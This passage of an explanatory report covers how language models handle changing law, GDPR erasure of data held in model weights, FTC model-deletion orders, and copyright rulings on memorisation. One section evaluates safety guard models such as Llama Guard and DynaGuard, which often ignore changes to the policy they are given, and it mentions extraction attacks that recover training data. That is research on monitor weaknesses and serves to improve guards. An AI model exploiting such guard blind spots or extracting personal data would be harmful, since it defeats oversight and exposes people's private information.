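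Date-filtered retrieval raised the share of correct outcomes to between 83% and 87%, while ordinary web search raised it to only 47% for ChatGPT and 63% for Claude. When the researchers asked newer models about past versions of the law, those with web search scored about 20 percentage points higher on recent periods than on older ones. Search engines rank recent pages higher, so they often return the current law for a dispute governed by an earlier version.

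Cymbler and colleagues asked eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 209 questions about past French tax rules. On average, the models answered 3.0% correctly from memory, 2.7% when given the current version of the right article, and 98.3% when given an ordinary search over a store of articles labelled by date.

The researchers acknowledge that the two low figures partly reflect how they chose the questions. They dropped any question that one of the models could answer from memory in four attempts, and nearly all those whose answer still stood in the current text. So the study doesn't measure how often models get tax questions wrong in general. The 98.3% is more informative, because it shows that models of very different sizes can read off the right answer once they have the right version of the text. But the answer to each of these questions is a single figure, and more than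 four-fifths of the questions cite the article that contains it.

In real disputes, the facts come first and someone has to find the relevant law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues studied this using decisions of Thai courts. Of 156,650 decisions, 50.7% cite law that has since changed, rising to 67.1% for the Supreme Court. In one case from 2014, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a payment from the social security fund. The court refused because the section in force did not list siblings as heirs. Parliament added siblings in 2015. Given the old text, a model reached the same result as the court, but given the current text, it awarded the sister the payment.

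The researchers repeated this swap with 13 open-weight models on all 1,670 cases. On a scale from 0 to 10, using the current text lowered scores by 0.25 where the law had been amended and by 0.79 where it had been repealed. Scores did not fall when an amendment changed only the wording, but they fell by 0.45 when it changed the rule itself. These losses are modest, partly because the models did poorly even with the correct law; none scored above 5.8. The version of the law affected the models' reasoning more than their verdicts. With the right version of an amended law, they agreed with the court only 1.6 percentage points more often.

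Retrieval helped these models less than it had helped with French tax. Searching the law in force at the time, rather than current law, recovered 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law. The search succeeded only 48% of the time in finding the sections the court had used. Some of the weaker models hardly searched at all, so a provider can get poor answers even with a perfect store of dated statutes.

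The strongest models can recall much more law. In a ranking of 33 models on 500 of the Thai cases in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 7.78 when it could search the law in force, and it scored 7.40 from memory alone. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reached 6.39 with the search tool. The researchers did not repeat the swap of versions with the leading models, so it is unclear how much an outdated text would mislead them. Other legal benchmarks can't answer this, because none of the 53 that the team examined graded whether a model had used the right version of the law.

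### Whether the verdict depends on the rule

Supplying the right rule is only useful if the model's answer depends on it. *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, October 2026) tested this by giving five models a rule and a description of a situation, and asking whether the situation complied with the rule. The 3,946 cases covered 20 domains, including the GDPR, the AI Act, American health privacy law, money-laundering rules, and the policies of platforms such as Reddit. The labels came from texts about enforcement.

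The researchers then kept the situation the same but deleted the rule, replaced it with one from a different domain, or negated it by changing "must" to "must not". For example, if a platform must delete a user's data on request, refusing is a violation. If the rule becomes that the platform must not delete the data, refusing complies with it, and a model that relies on the rule should change its verdict.

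Their score, Output Compliance Sensitivity (OCS), records whether this happens. For a model *M*, a situation *d*, a rule *R* and its altered version *R*′, it is

OCS = 1 if *M*(*d*, *R*) ≠ *M*(*d*, *R*′), and 0 otherwise.

Across all models and domains, deleting the rule changed 5.3% of verdicts, negating it changed 7.0%, and swapping it changed 8.2%.

| Model | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it | Verdicts changed by deleting | By swapping | By negating |
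|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.3% | 90.7% | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9% | 91.4% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.9% | 87.5% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.3% | 91.6% | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 50.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Sadhu and colleagues compare these rates with about 50%, which is roughly what the four general models would show if their verdicts before and after the change were unrelated. This is a weak baseline, because both verdicts concern the same situation and should be related. Two of the general models were slightly more accurate without any rule than with it. When the rule came from an unrelated domain, the general models still gave the original "correct" verdict in 83% to 90% of cases.

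The guard model, Llama Guard 3, was right only 51% of the time, barely better than chance, against 90% to 92% for the general models. It answered "compliant" to almost everything. Meta trained it to recognise 14 fixed categories of harmful content, and the researchers put the legal rule where those categories normally go. This result is a good reason not to use an ordinary safety filter as a legal checker, but it has little bearing on guards trained to read new policies.

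### Why low sensitivity is not proof of ignoring the rule

A verdict can stay the same for legitimate reasons. If a situation describes a company that sold medical records and hid this from its patients, a reader can suspect a violation without seeing the statute. The high accuracy without any rule suggests that many descriptions in this dataset reveal the answer. A model may also apply a well-known law, such as the GDPR, that it learned in training.

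The test's standard prompt cut each rule off after 300 characters, or about 50 words, so it may sometimes have left out the decisive clause. The score also measures only whether a verdict changed, not whether the altered rule legally required a change.

To exclude the easy cases, Sadhu and colleagues looked at those a model had judged correctly with the rule and incorrectly without it. Each general model had between 94 and 187 such cases, or about 2% to 5% of the total. Swapping the rule in these cases changed between 73% and 78% of the general models' verdicts, so the models evidently can respond to a rule when the answer depends on it.

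This control is less decisive than it looks because the researchers selected cases in which removing the correct rule had already changed the verdict, and swapping the rule also removes the correct one. They calculated that unrelated verdicts would differ in 67% to 72% of these cases, and only Llama 3.1 8B clearly exceeded its expected rate. Negating the rule changed only 33% to 52% of verdicts, in even smaller groups of cases.

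For a provider facing a new law, the cases that matter are the few where the old and new rules give different answers. If those cases make up 3% of a test, a system can get them all wrong and still score 97%. A model that relies on its memory of the law will do worst just after the law changes.

The researchers tried two ways of making the models give the rule more weight. They asked each model to quote the relevant clause before giving its verdict, which did not significantly improve any of them and made Qwen2.5 worse. They also adjusted the internal activity of two Llama models during the test, which did not significantly improve the results either. Results varied with the material. On a set of contract questions, where each case closely matches the clause it concerns, Llama 3.3 70B changed 32% of its verdicts, about four times the share in the main test.

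All five were open-weight models from 2024, and none was a frontier model. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so these percentages may not apply to them. Their greater capability doesn't show that they rely on the supplied rule, since a model that learned the law better in training can more often answer without using the supplied text.

### Guards and citations under the same kind of test

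DynaGuard often misses changes to a policy, even though it was trained to read policies and so should do better than Llama Guard 3. Li and colleagues tested it on conversations that broke one or more rules in a policy, then removed only the broken rules, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model from the family on which DynaGuard is built, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it could reason first. Li and colleagues were presenting a rival guard, but the comparison with a general model still counts against DynaGuard. Its special training seems to have taught it what violations usually look like but made it somewhat worse at reading the policy.

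More recent commercial models have the same weakness, at least with images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same images under different policies, such as one that allows nudity in medical teaching and another that bans it everywhere. Its score gives credit only when a model handles the change in policy correctly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8. None of the existing specialised guards scored above 11.

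A correct citation doesn't show that a model is following the rule. The seven models in *Cited but Not Consulted* named the right statute or precedent in 67% to 100% of their answers. When the researchers changed the legal authority, the verdict changed in at most 22% of cases on one set of American precedents, and in 30% to 77% on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court. Examining the model's internal activity doesn't seem to help either. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an earlier study by Sadhu's team, found that detectors based on this activity respond to how risky a text seems in general, rather than to whether it breaks the rule supplied.

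The most promising remedy is to train a guard on the same content under opposing policies. Song and colleagues trained a small guard on images, each paired with one policy that permits it and one that forbids it, so that the guard could succeed only by reading the policy. It scored 72.1, well ahead of the commercial models. *SingGuard* (2026) uses the same idea and warns that placing a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee that a guard will adapt to it. The provider has to pay for this training, but won't have to pay again for each new rule if the skill carries over to policies not seen in training.

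Pairs are also an easy way to check a finished system. The tenancy company could ask its chatbot whether an emailed objection was valid, once for 20 December 2024 and once for 20 February 2025, with every other detail the same. The answer should change from no to yes. If it doesn't, the chatbot is not applying the amendment, even if it cites Section 574b both times.

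## Does the right to erasure cover what a model has learned?

New instructions, guard models and statutes labelled with dates can correct what the tenancy chatbot tells users about the law. They do little for Ms Adler, whose 2016 eviction the chatbot recounts, because she wants the company to stop holding the story. The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but none of its articles mentions trained models. Lawyers and regulators disagree about whether weights contain personal data and how much a company must do to comply with a valid request.

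### One request under the GDPR

Article 17 lets a person demand erasure "without undue delay", but only on certain grounds. These include that the company no longer needs the data, that it processed the data unlawfully, that the person has withdrawn consent, or that the person objects to the processing under Article 21. Ms Adler never gave consent, so her best route is to object. The company will probably answer that it trained on news pages under its "legitimate interests", a legal basis private firms often use for collecting web pages. Once she objects because of her own situation, the company has to show compelling reasons that override her interests. That will be hard, since a chatbot can explain termination notices without using the names of evicted tenants.

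The right to erasure has exceptions for freedom of expression, legal duties, legal claims, and research that erasure would seriously impair. The news site could rely on freedom of expression to keep its article online, but a company that copied the article as training data has a weaker claim to that exception.

Article 16 covers inaccurate data. If the chatbot says that Ms Adler owed rent, when in fact the landlord wanted the flat for his family, she can demand a correction. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies nearly identical British rules. Its *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* notes that a company's overriding interests can defeat a request for erasure, but not a request for rectification if the person can prove the error. Under Article 19, the company must also report the correction or erasure to anyone to whom it disclosed the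 data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Those recipients could include firms that hold copies of the model.

Articles 11 and 12(2) limit these rights. A company whose purposes do not require it to identify people need not keep or collect extra information just to answer their requests. If it cannot identify the person, the rights to rectification and erasure do not apply, unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. The company may refuse only if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person. Ms Adler should therefore send a link to the article and a copy of the chatbot's answer along with her name, so that the company knows what text to look for.

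### Do weights contain personal data?

The Hamburg data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that language models do not contain personal data. A model splits a name into tokens and stores numerical relationships between them. In the authority's view, neither the tokens nor the relationships carry information about a particular person. The authority knew that researchers had extracted personal data from models, but it thought such attacks generally took disproportionate effort, and European law disregards means of identification that nobody is reasonably likely to use. It concluded that a person's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself, and that unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

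On this view, Ms Adler could act against the chatbot's answers and the company's copy of the article, but she could not demand anything about the model's weights.

The argument about tokens would also imply that databases and compressed files contain no personal data. A single letter in a customer database carries no information about anyone, and neither does a single byte of a compressed file, yet both the database and the file contain personal data because someone can read it back out. The dispute is therefore about how easily people can recover the data, and the evidence for Hamburg's position has weakened since Cooper and colleagues extracted nearly a whole novel from a model. Hamburg's conclusion may still be right about most of the people in a large training set, because the model may have kept nothing recoverable about someone whose name appeared once.

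The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, chose a case-by-case test in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of someone extracting data about people in the training set directly from the model, and of someone obtaining such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider every means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Grasshoff and colleagues quote the Board's warning that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it.

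The provider has to supply the evidence. The Opinion lists documentation of how the provider chose and cleaned the data, how it trained the model, and how the model performed under extraction attacks. If an authority finds the documents unconvincing, it can conclude that the provider has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The company behind the tenancy chatbot could hardly pass this test for Ms Adler if the model outputs her story with the search tool switched off.

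According to the Opinion, if a provider developed a model unlawfully, an authority can fine the provider, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the provider to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If that is not possible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. Ms Adler can ask an authority to use these powers but cannot use them herself. Hamburg's position still holds in one case, because the Board accepts that if a provider makes a model truly anonymous before using it, the earlier breach should not affect the later use.

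An EDPB opinion guides national authorities but does not bind courts. Courts have already disagreed about whether a model's weights can be a copy of a work, which is the parallel question in copyright law.

California settled the definition by statute. Since 1 January 2025, the state's privacy act, as amended by AB 1008, has recognised that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The act would not help someone in Ms Adler's position, though it sounds more generous than the European test. It excludes information lawfully available to the public, including most news reports, and its right to deletion covers only data that a business collected from the person making the request. A tenant would have a better case if she had typed her troubles into the chatbot and the company had then used her messages for training.

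### Finding one person in a model

Even if the company accepts that its weights may contain personal data, it has to find out whether they contain Ms Adler's. It can ask the chatbot about her, but one wording of the question may produce the story when another doesn't, and the answer may be about someone else with the same name.

The usual audits are not designed to find one person's data in a model. Grasshoff and colleagues describe the most mature kind, in which developers plant random pieces of information, called canaries, in the training data and later test whether the model reveals them. This measures how much a model leaks in general, and a company can do it only if it controls the training. Searching the weights for one person's data can also harm others, because an attack strong enough to extract it may extract other people's data too.

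The French authority, the CNIL, concludes from this that "it does not seem possible today, in the general case", to identify a particular person in a model, and that a controller may be able to demonstrate this. Grasshoff and colleagues, who quote the guidance, warn that a broad reading would give controllers a dangerous loophole. Almost any provider could then refuse almost any request on the same grounds.

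When the ICO consulted on these rights in 2024, technology trade bodies argued that data in a model is not personal data if the developer cannot tell whom it relates to. The ICO rejected this as a blanket excuse. It expects companies to assess case by case whether they can identify a person, and to give people an easy way to send further details.

Companies and their critics also disagree about how much companies should prepare for erasure requests. The law firm Cripps told the ICO that controllers are responsible for storing data with enough labels to find everything they hold on a person. The CNIL puts more weight on holding as little data as possible. It advises that a controller who cannot identify people need not keep the training data just to be able to answer requests, for instance by retraining. This protects privacy, because companies don't have to keep files on everyone in case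 someone asks to be forgotten. But a provider can then delete its dataset in the name of privacy and lose the means of removing anyone from the model.

The excuse is much weaker against a person who can point to a specific text. The company cannot list everyone its weights might describe, but it can test whether the model memorised a particular text by comparing it with similar text that the model never processed. A clear difference in the probabilities the model assigns to them would be good evidence against the company. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence in its favour, because the model might have learned the story from a paraphrase. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest that such audits may conflict with Article 11, which they read as prohibiting extra processing merely to identify someone. But Article 11 only relieves the company of an obligation to do such processing. It does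 not stop the company from running the check on a text that Ms Adler has sent for that purpose.

Acting before training would be easier. The CNIL's *AI and GDPR* tells developers to inform people when a model may memorise their data. *CNIL’s Recommendations on AI and the GDPR* adds that developers who collect sensitive data should leave a reasonable period before they train on it, so that people can use their rights first. But people can object only to collection they know about. If the company met its duty with a general notice on its own website, Ms Adler had no reason to read it until the chatbot was already telling her story.

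### Can a person demand retraining?

Suppose the check shows that the model has memorised the article. Juliussen, Rui and Johansen argued in *Algorithms that forget* (2023) that a person in this position can demand that the company retrain the model from scratch without the data. They reason that full retraining is the only method of unlearning with a proven guarantee, so a company that uses anything less cannot show that it has erased the data. Grasshoff and colleagues quote them as saying that a request for full retraining "has a legal basis in Art. 17".

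The argument for full retraining is strongest on proof. The GDPR makes the controller responsible for demonstrating compliance, and a company that has merely adjusted the weights has done little to demonstrate it. But Article 17 requires a result and does not prescribe a method. Austria's data protection authority accepted in 2018 that a company could answer an erasure request by making the data anonymous. By the same logic, a company that used a cheaper method than retraining would meet the EDPB's test if it could show that nobody is reasonably likely to recover Ms Adler's story. Retraining removes all of the article's influence on the model, including a minute effect on its grammar, and it is hard to see why she would be entitled to that. Some exact methods also retrain only part of a suitably designed model, so full retraining is not the only option that guarantees removal.

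In its guidance, however, the CNIL considers that a company may in principle reject an erasure request because retraining is so expensive. Some lawyers agree, including the law firm Bristows, which wrote that retraining a model for each opt-out would involve "disproportionate and prohibitive efforts and costs". The GDPR's preamble partly supports this view, since it requires data protection to be balanced against other rights, including the freedom to conduct a business.

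The wording of the articles weighs against the CNIL's position. Article 17(2) mentions the cost of implementation, but only for the separate duty to inform other controllers about data a company has made public. Article 19 refers to disproportionate effort, but only for notifying recipients. The duty to erase has no such limit, although legislators could have included one as they did for the other two duties. A general defence of cost would also give the weakest duties to the providers with the largest models, which hold data on the most people. It would reward companies for ignoring Article 25, which requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the start.

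Much of the estimated cost comes from assuming that the company retrains for every request. If a training run costs €2 million and 60 people a year make valid requests, retraining each time would cost €120 million. Four runs a year, each leaving out the data of everyone who had asked by then, would cost €8 million. Leaving their data out of the next model the company was going to train anyway would add little cost. Timing would still be a problem, because a company normally has one month to act on a request, or three in complex cases, and a large training run alone can take months.

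Neither position works well as a general rule. Cost is a good reason to let a company group requests together, use a cheaper method that it can show works, and block the output in the meantime. It is a poor reason to do nothing, especially if the company had no right to use the data in the first place. A German court probably wouldn't make the tenancy company spend €2 million because of one news report that a filter can hide, but it might if the model had memorised the medical records of thousands of patients.

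But the filter would not count as erasure. In the ICO's consultation, developers and industry groups called retraining impractical and wanted to use output filters to handle erasure and rectification. Civil society groups replied that a model is unlawful if its developer cannot uphold people's rights, and that the developer must retrain it. The ICO agreed with the developers that the right to erasure is not absolute, but warned that filters may not be enough because the data stays in the model. It added that a company without effective tools for answering requests may be processing data unlawfully, depending on its legal basis. This position is stricter than the CNIL's, although the two regulators apply almost the same law.

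### When the model makes the story up

Erasure is an even worse fit for statements that weren't in any training document. The Austrian campaign group noyb has brought two complaints about such statements against OpenAI.

In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI told the man that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts with his name, but that would also have blocked everything else about him. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man with no criminal record. ChatGPT's output had falsely described him as serving 21 years for murdering two of his sons, alongside true details such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the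 model.

By then, ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people, and it no longer repeated the murder story. noyb was concerned that the false data might still be in the weights, but it may never have been there in a form OpenAI could find and delete. A model that has learned the usual pattern of Norwegian crime reports can invent one about an unfamiliar name, and would probably still do so if it were retrained without any page that mentioned Holmen. In cases like his, a correct answer is a more useful remedy than deletion, so Article 16 is more important than Article 17. But OpenAI's response to the first complaint suggests that a provider may find it harder to correct an answer than to suppress it.

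The Italian authority, the Garante, had run into the same problem a year earlier. It temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. As a condition of lifting the block, it required OpenAI to let people have false statements about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI restored the service in April with a way to request erasure, but said it could not yet correct inaccuracies. In December 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million, chiefly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and failing to inform people properly. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. Upholding it would not have established whether people can have data removed from the weights.

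OpenAI opened its European headquarters in Dublin during the Italian investigation, which made Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) its lead regulator under the GDPR. The Garante sent its file to the DPC to deal with any continuing infringements. The DPC received the Austrian complaint in September 2024 and said in March 2025 that it was still handling it.

### What regulators said in 2026

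Ireland's position matters more than most because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters there. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. Companies voluntarily discuss a product with the regulator before they start processing data, and the regulator tries to influence the design. The report has a section on the right to object but none on erasure. This suits supervision that takes place before training, when a successful objection can still keep a person's data out of the dataset.

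The EDPB has concentrated on the same stage. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted in draft on 7 July for public consultation, cover private companies that collect web pages for training or pay others to do so. Under the guidelines, companies should define what data they need, exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping, and delete or anonymise personal data as soon as possible. A company that relies on legitimate interests can strengthen its case by making people's rights easier to use and by limiting memorisation. Helping people erase their data is therefore partly a way to make the original training lawful, but the guidelines have no section on how to remove a person from a finished model.

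The GDPR prohibits most processing of sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, but a company that scrapes millions of pages will inevitably collect some. Jameson explains in *Mind the gap* that the EDPB borrows a solution from *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about search engines. Incidental collection may escape the strict prohibition if the activity resembles that of a search engine and the company did not intend to collect the data, could not easily have known beforehand that it would, and takes measures to prevent the data from spreading. The court could be lenient with search engines because they can remove a link when someone asks, but model providers that claim the same leniency cannot yet offer that remedy.

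The UK regulator has been the most candid about the problem. In 2025 it set up a programme to supervise developers of large general-purpose models and chose 11 companies based on their UK market share, their use of higher-risk training data and the risk that they would break the rules (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). It paused its work with one of them, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the Grok chatbot. On 8 October 2026 it announced changes made or promised by the other ten: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

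DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) lists the improvements as clearer information, stronger ways for people to use their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. The examples in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* are modest. Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes their data at each stage of development. Apple promised to add details about its training data and exclusion filters to its privacy documents. Changes like these could help Ms Adler find out where to send her request, but they would not remove her story from a model.

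*Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports the ICO's concern that people can increasingly extract training data from models, including passwords and email signatures. But in the same announcement, the ICO acknowledged that current training methods make it technically difficult to comply with British data protection law. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's summary of press coverage, says the ICO also accepts that removing a person's details from a trained model is still an open problem.

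The ICO warned in December 2024 that developers without effective tools might be processing data unlawfully. Less than two years later, it was monitoring promises from ten developers and raising what it called "these boundaries of the law" with the government. Ministers could change the law to fit the way companies train models, which would make the current practice lawful without giving people a way to have their data removed from the weights. If they don't, the ICO will have to decide how long to tolerate a practice it has publicly described as hard to reconcile with the rules it enforces.

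## When have courts and regulators ordered models or training data deleted?

Ms Adler wants one news story removed from one model, but a regulator or court may order a company to destroy a whole model if it had no right to the training data. European data protection authorities can do this where it is proportionate, according to the European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already obtained such orders, though the companies ran facial recognition systems and a diet app rather than chatbots.

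### Three FTC orders

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The Harvard law publication JOLT Digest reported that the company used its customers' photos to develop facial recognition software, which it sold to other businesses under a different name. According to the FTC, Everalbum also told people who closed their accounts that it would delete their photos, but kept them until at least October 2019.

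In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete those photos, the facial data of users who had not expressly consented to its use, and the facial recognition models. A summary by the law firm Weil, *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*, quotes the settlement as covering any models "developed in whole or in part" with the users' biometric data. The company also accepted reporting and compliance duties for 20 years. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the deletion of the models an "important course correction" because earlier settlements had let companies keep what they had built from such data.

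WW, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app for children called Kurbo. The FTC alleged that WW kept children's data indefinitely unless a parent asked WW to delete it. Under the 2022 settlement, WW had to destroy any data it had collected without proper parental notice and consent, unless parents had since agreed to let WW keep it. WW also had to destroy any models or algorithms developed even partly from children's data. It had 90 days to do this and confirm it in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022).

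Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system had wrongly flagged many customers. A settlement announced in December 2023 banned the company from using the technology for five years. According to the FTC, Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same. HIPAA Journal reports that the company had 45 days to delete its photos and videos, and 60 days to identify all recipients and tell them to delete their copies.

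A company could comply with these orders by deleting files, without anyone having to examine a model's weights. WW's proof of compliance was its own sworn statement.

### Why these orders are weak precedents for language models

All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could have forced them to delete a model. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, which sets out Rite Aid's settlement, relies on a general ban on unfair business practices, not an AI statute. A provider that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would have far more reason to fight such an order than the owner of a photo app that had already shut down.

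The WW order may not have destroyed any model. *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points out that the FTC never alleged that Kurbo had trained or used an algorithm with the children's data. Rite Aid's facial recognition technology came from outside vendors, which the FTC did not name, as the privacy group EPIC notes in *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*. The settlement bound Rite Aid, which could tell its vendors to delete data or models but could not delete them from the vendors' computers itself.

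Everalbum's case is the closest to that of a chatbot provider, because the company trained models on photos it had no right to use for that purpose. But those models did one job and were trained on photos from one app's customers. A large language model learns from text by millions of people, and the provider may have collected most of it lawfully. Read literally, the phrase "in whole or in part" would require deleting the entire model because of a single wrongly collected page. It is unclear from the settlements whether a court would accept that reading.

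### Song lyrics in Munich

Under copyright law, a US court can also order the destruction of infringing copies and of the articles used to make them, and The New York Times has asked for this in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Whether this remedy extends to a model depends largely on whether its weights are a copy. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. They observe that courts had never before had to decide whether stored information is a copy if it might or might not reproduce the work. In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite results on this question, a week apart.

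GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the chatbot repeated large parts of them word for word when asked simple questions.

The court agreed that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics and treated this storage as reproduction under copyright law, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The probabilities of the memorised tokens, which supported this finding, were "often close to 100%", according to a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. At 99.9% per token, a model would produce a 100-token verse exactly about 90% of the time.

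OpenAI relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works to analyse them. The court ruled that a lyric stored in the finished model no longer serves any analysis, so the exception does not cover it.

The Munich Regional Court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, to give GEMA information, and to pay damages. It did not order the company to destroy its models. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court accepted that providers cannot easily remove training data from a model but held them responsible for preventing further infringements. The firm suggests filters, internal guidelines, licences, or retraining for future versions.

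A filter would address only part of the order. If the weights are an infringing copy, storing them in Germany infringes copyright even if no user receives any of the lyrics. OpenAI could move the weights to servers abroad, remove the lyrics from the model, or pay for a licence. GEMA may want a licence most, since the European Audiovisual Observatory reports that it intends to claim fees for training and for outputs. For a collecting society, the threat of losing the model is partly a way to make the provider negotiate.

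The ruling covers only the nine lyrics and is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

### Photographs in London

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in the High Court in London and said the company had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on Getty's pictures. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that by the trial Getty accepted it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. Getty dropped its copyright claims about training and outputs. The main remaining copyright question was whether Stability AI had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy", namely the model itself.

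The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an "article" under the statute. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights had never stored the photographs. Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025) explains that training on the photographs altered the weights, but the weights contained only learned patterns and features.

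Getty argues that a model is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright there (*Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*). The judge let Getty appeal on this point in December 2025. Tobitt (2025) quotes her view that it has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. If Getty wins, a model trained abroad on protected works could be an infringing copy in Britain even if it has memorised none of them.

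The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court had evidence that the model reproduced the complete lyrics of nine songs on request. The London case concerned an image model, with no remaining copyright claim about its outputs, and the legal argument was designed to succeed even if the model stored no copies. With evidence similar to Munich's, the London judge might have found it much harder to say that the weights stored nothing.

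Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a practical approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if people can extract it without much difficulty. Under that test, both results could be right, and the same model could contain a copy of one novel but not another. They find this unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases they discuss, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

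Other scholars disagree about when memorisation counts as reproduction. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, describes the Munich court's view as the prevailing one in German and international scholarship, with a minority arguing that memorisation is never reproduction. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* proposes that a copy exists only if people can perceive it through normal use. The text GEMA obtained with simple questions would arguably meet even that test, but some of the passages Cooper and colleagues measured would not, because a model would produce them only once in 10<sup>27</sup> attempts.

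### The EU's top court and the dolphins

The EU's Court of Justice could settle the question for all member states, but may not do so in its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, says that Google's Gemini chatbot infringed its rights as a press publisher, which are related to copyright but separate from it. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the publisher's example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When asked to summarise it, Gemini described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article.

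Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He recommended that the judges not answer the questions about training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He saw no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and this right covers only the "online use" of a press publication, which does not include training.

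In assessing Gemini's answers, Szpunar distinguished facts, which anyone may repeat, from the way an article expresses them. A chatbot that retrieves an article can infringe the publisher's right if it bypasses a paywall or similar barrier, or if its answer follows the wording so closely that the user no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it failed to take credible and effective measures to prevent it. The provider could fix either problem by changing the search tool or the outputs, without changing the model's weights.

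Szpunar added that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he said developers must not use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, and must respect machine-readable objections from rightholders. This need not contradict the Munich ruling, since a company may have been free to copy a song for analysis but not to keep it in a product. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) also discusses the trained model itself, but he warns that his views on these hypothetical matters will sometimes be only provisional.

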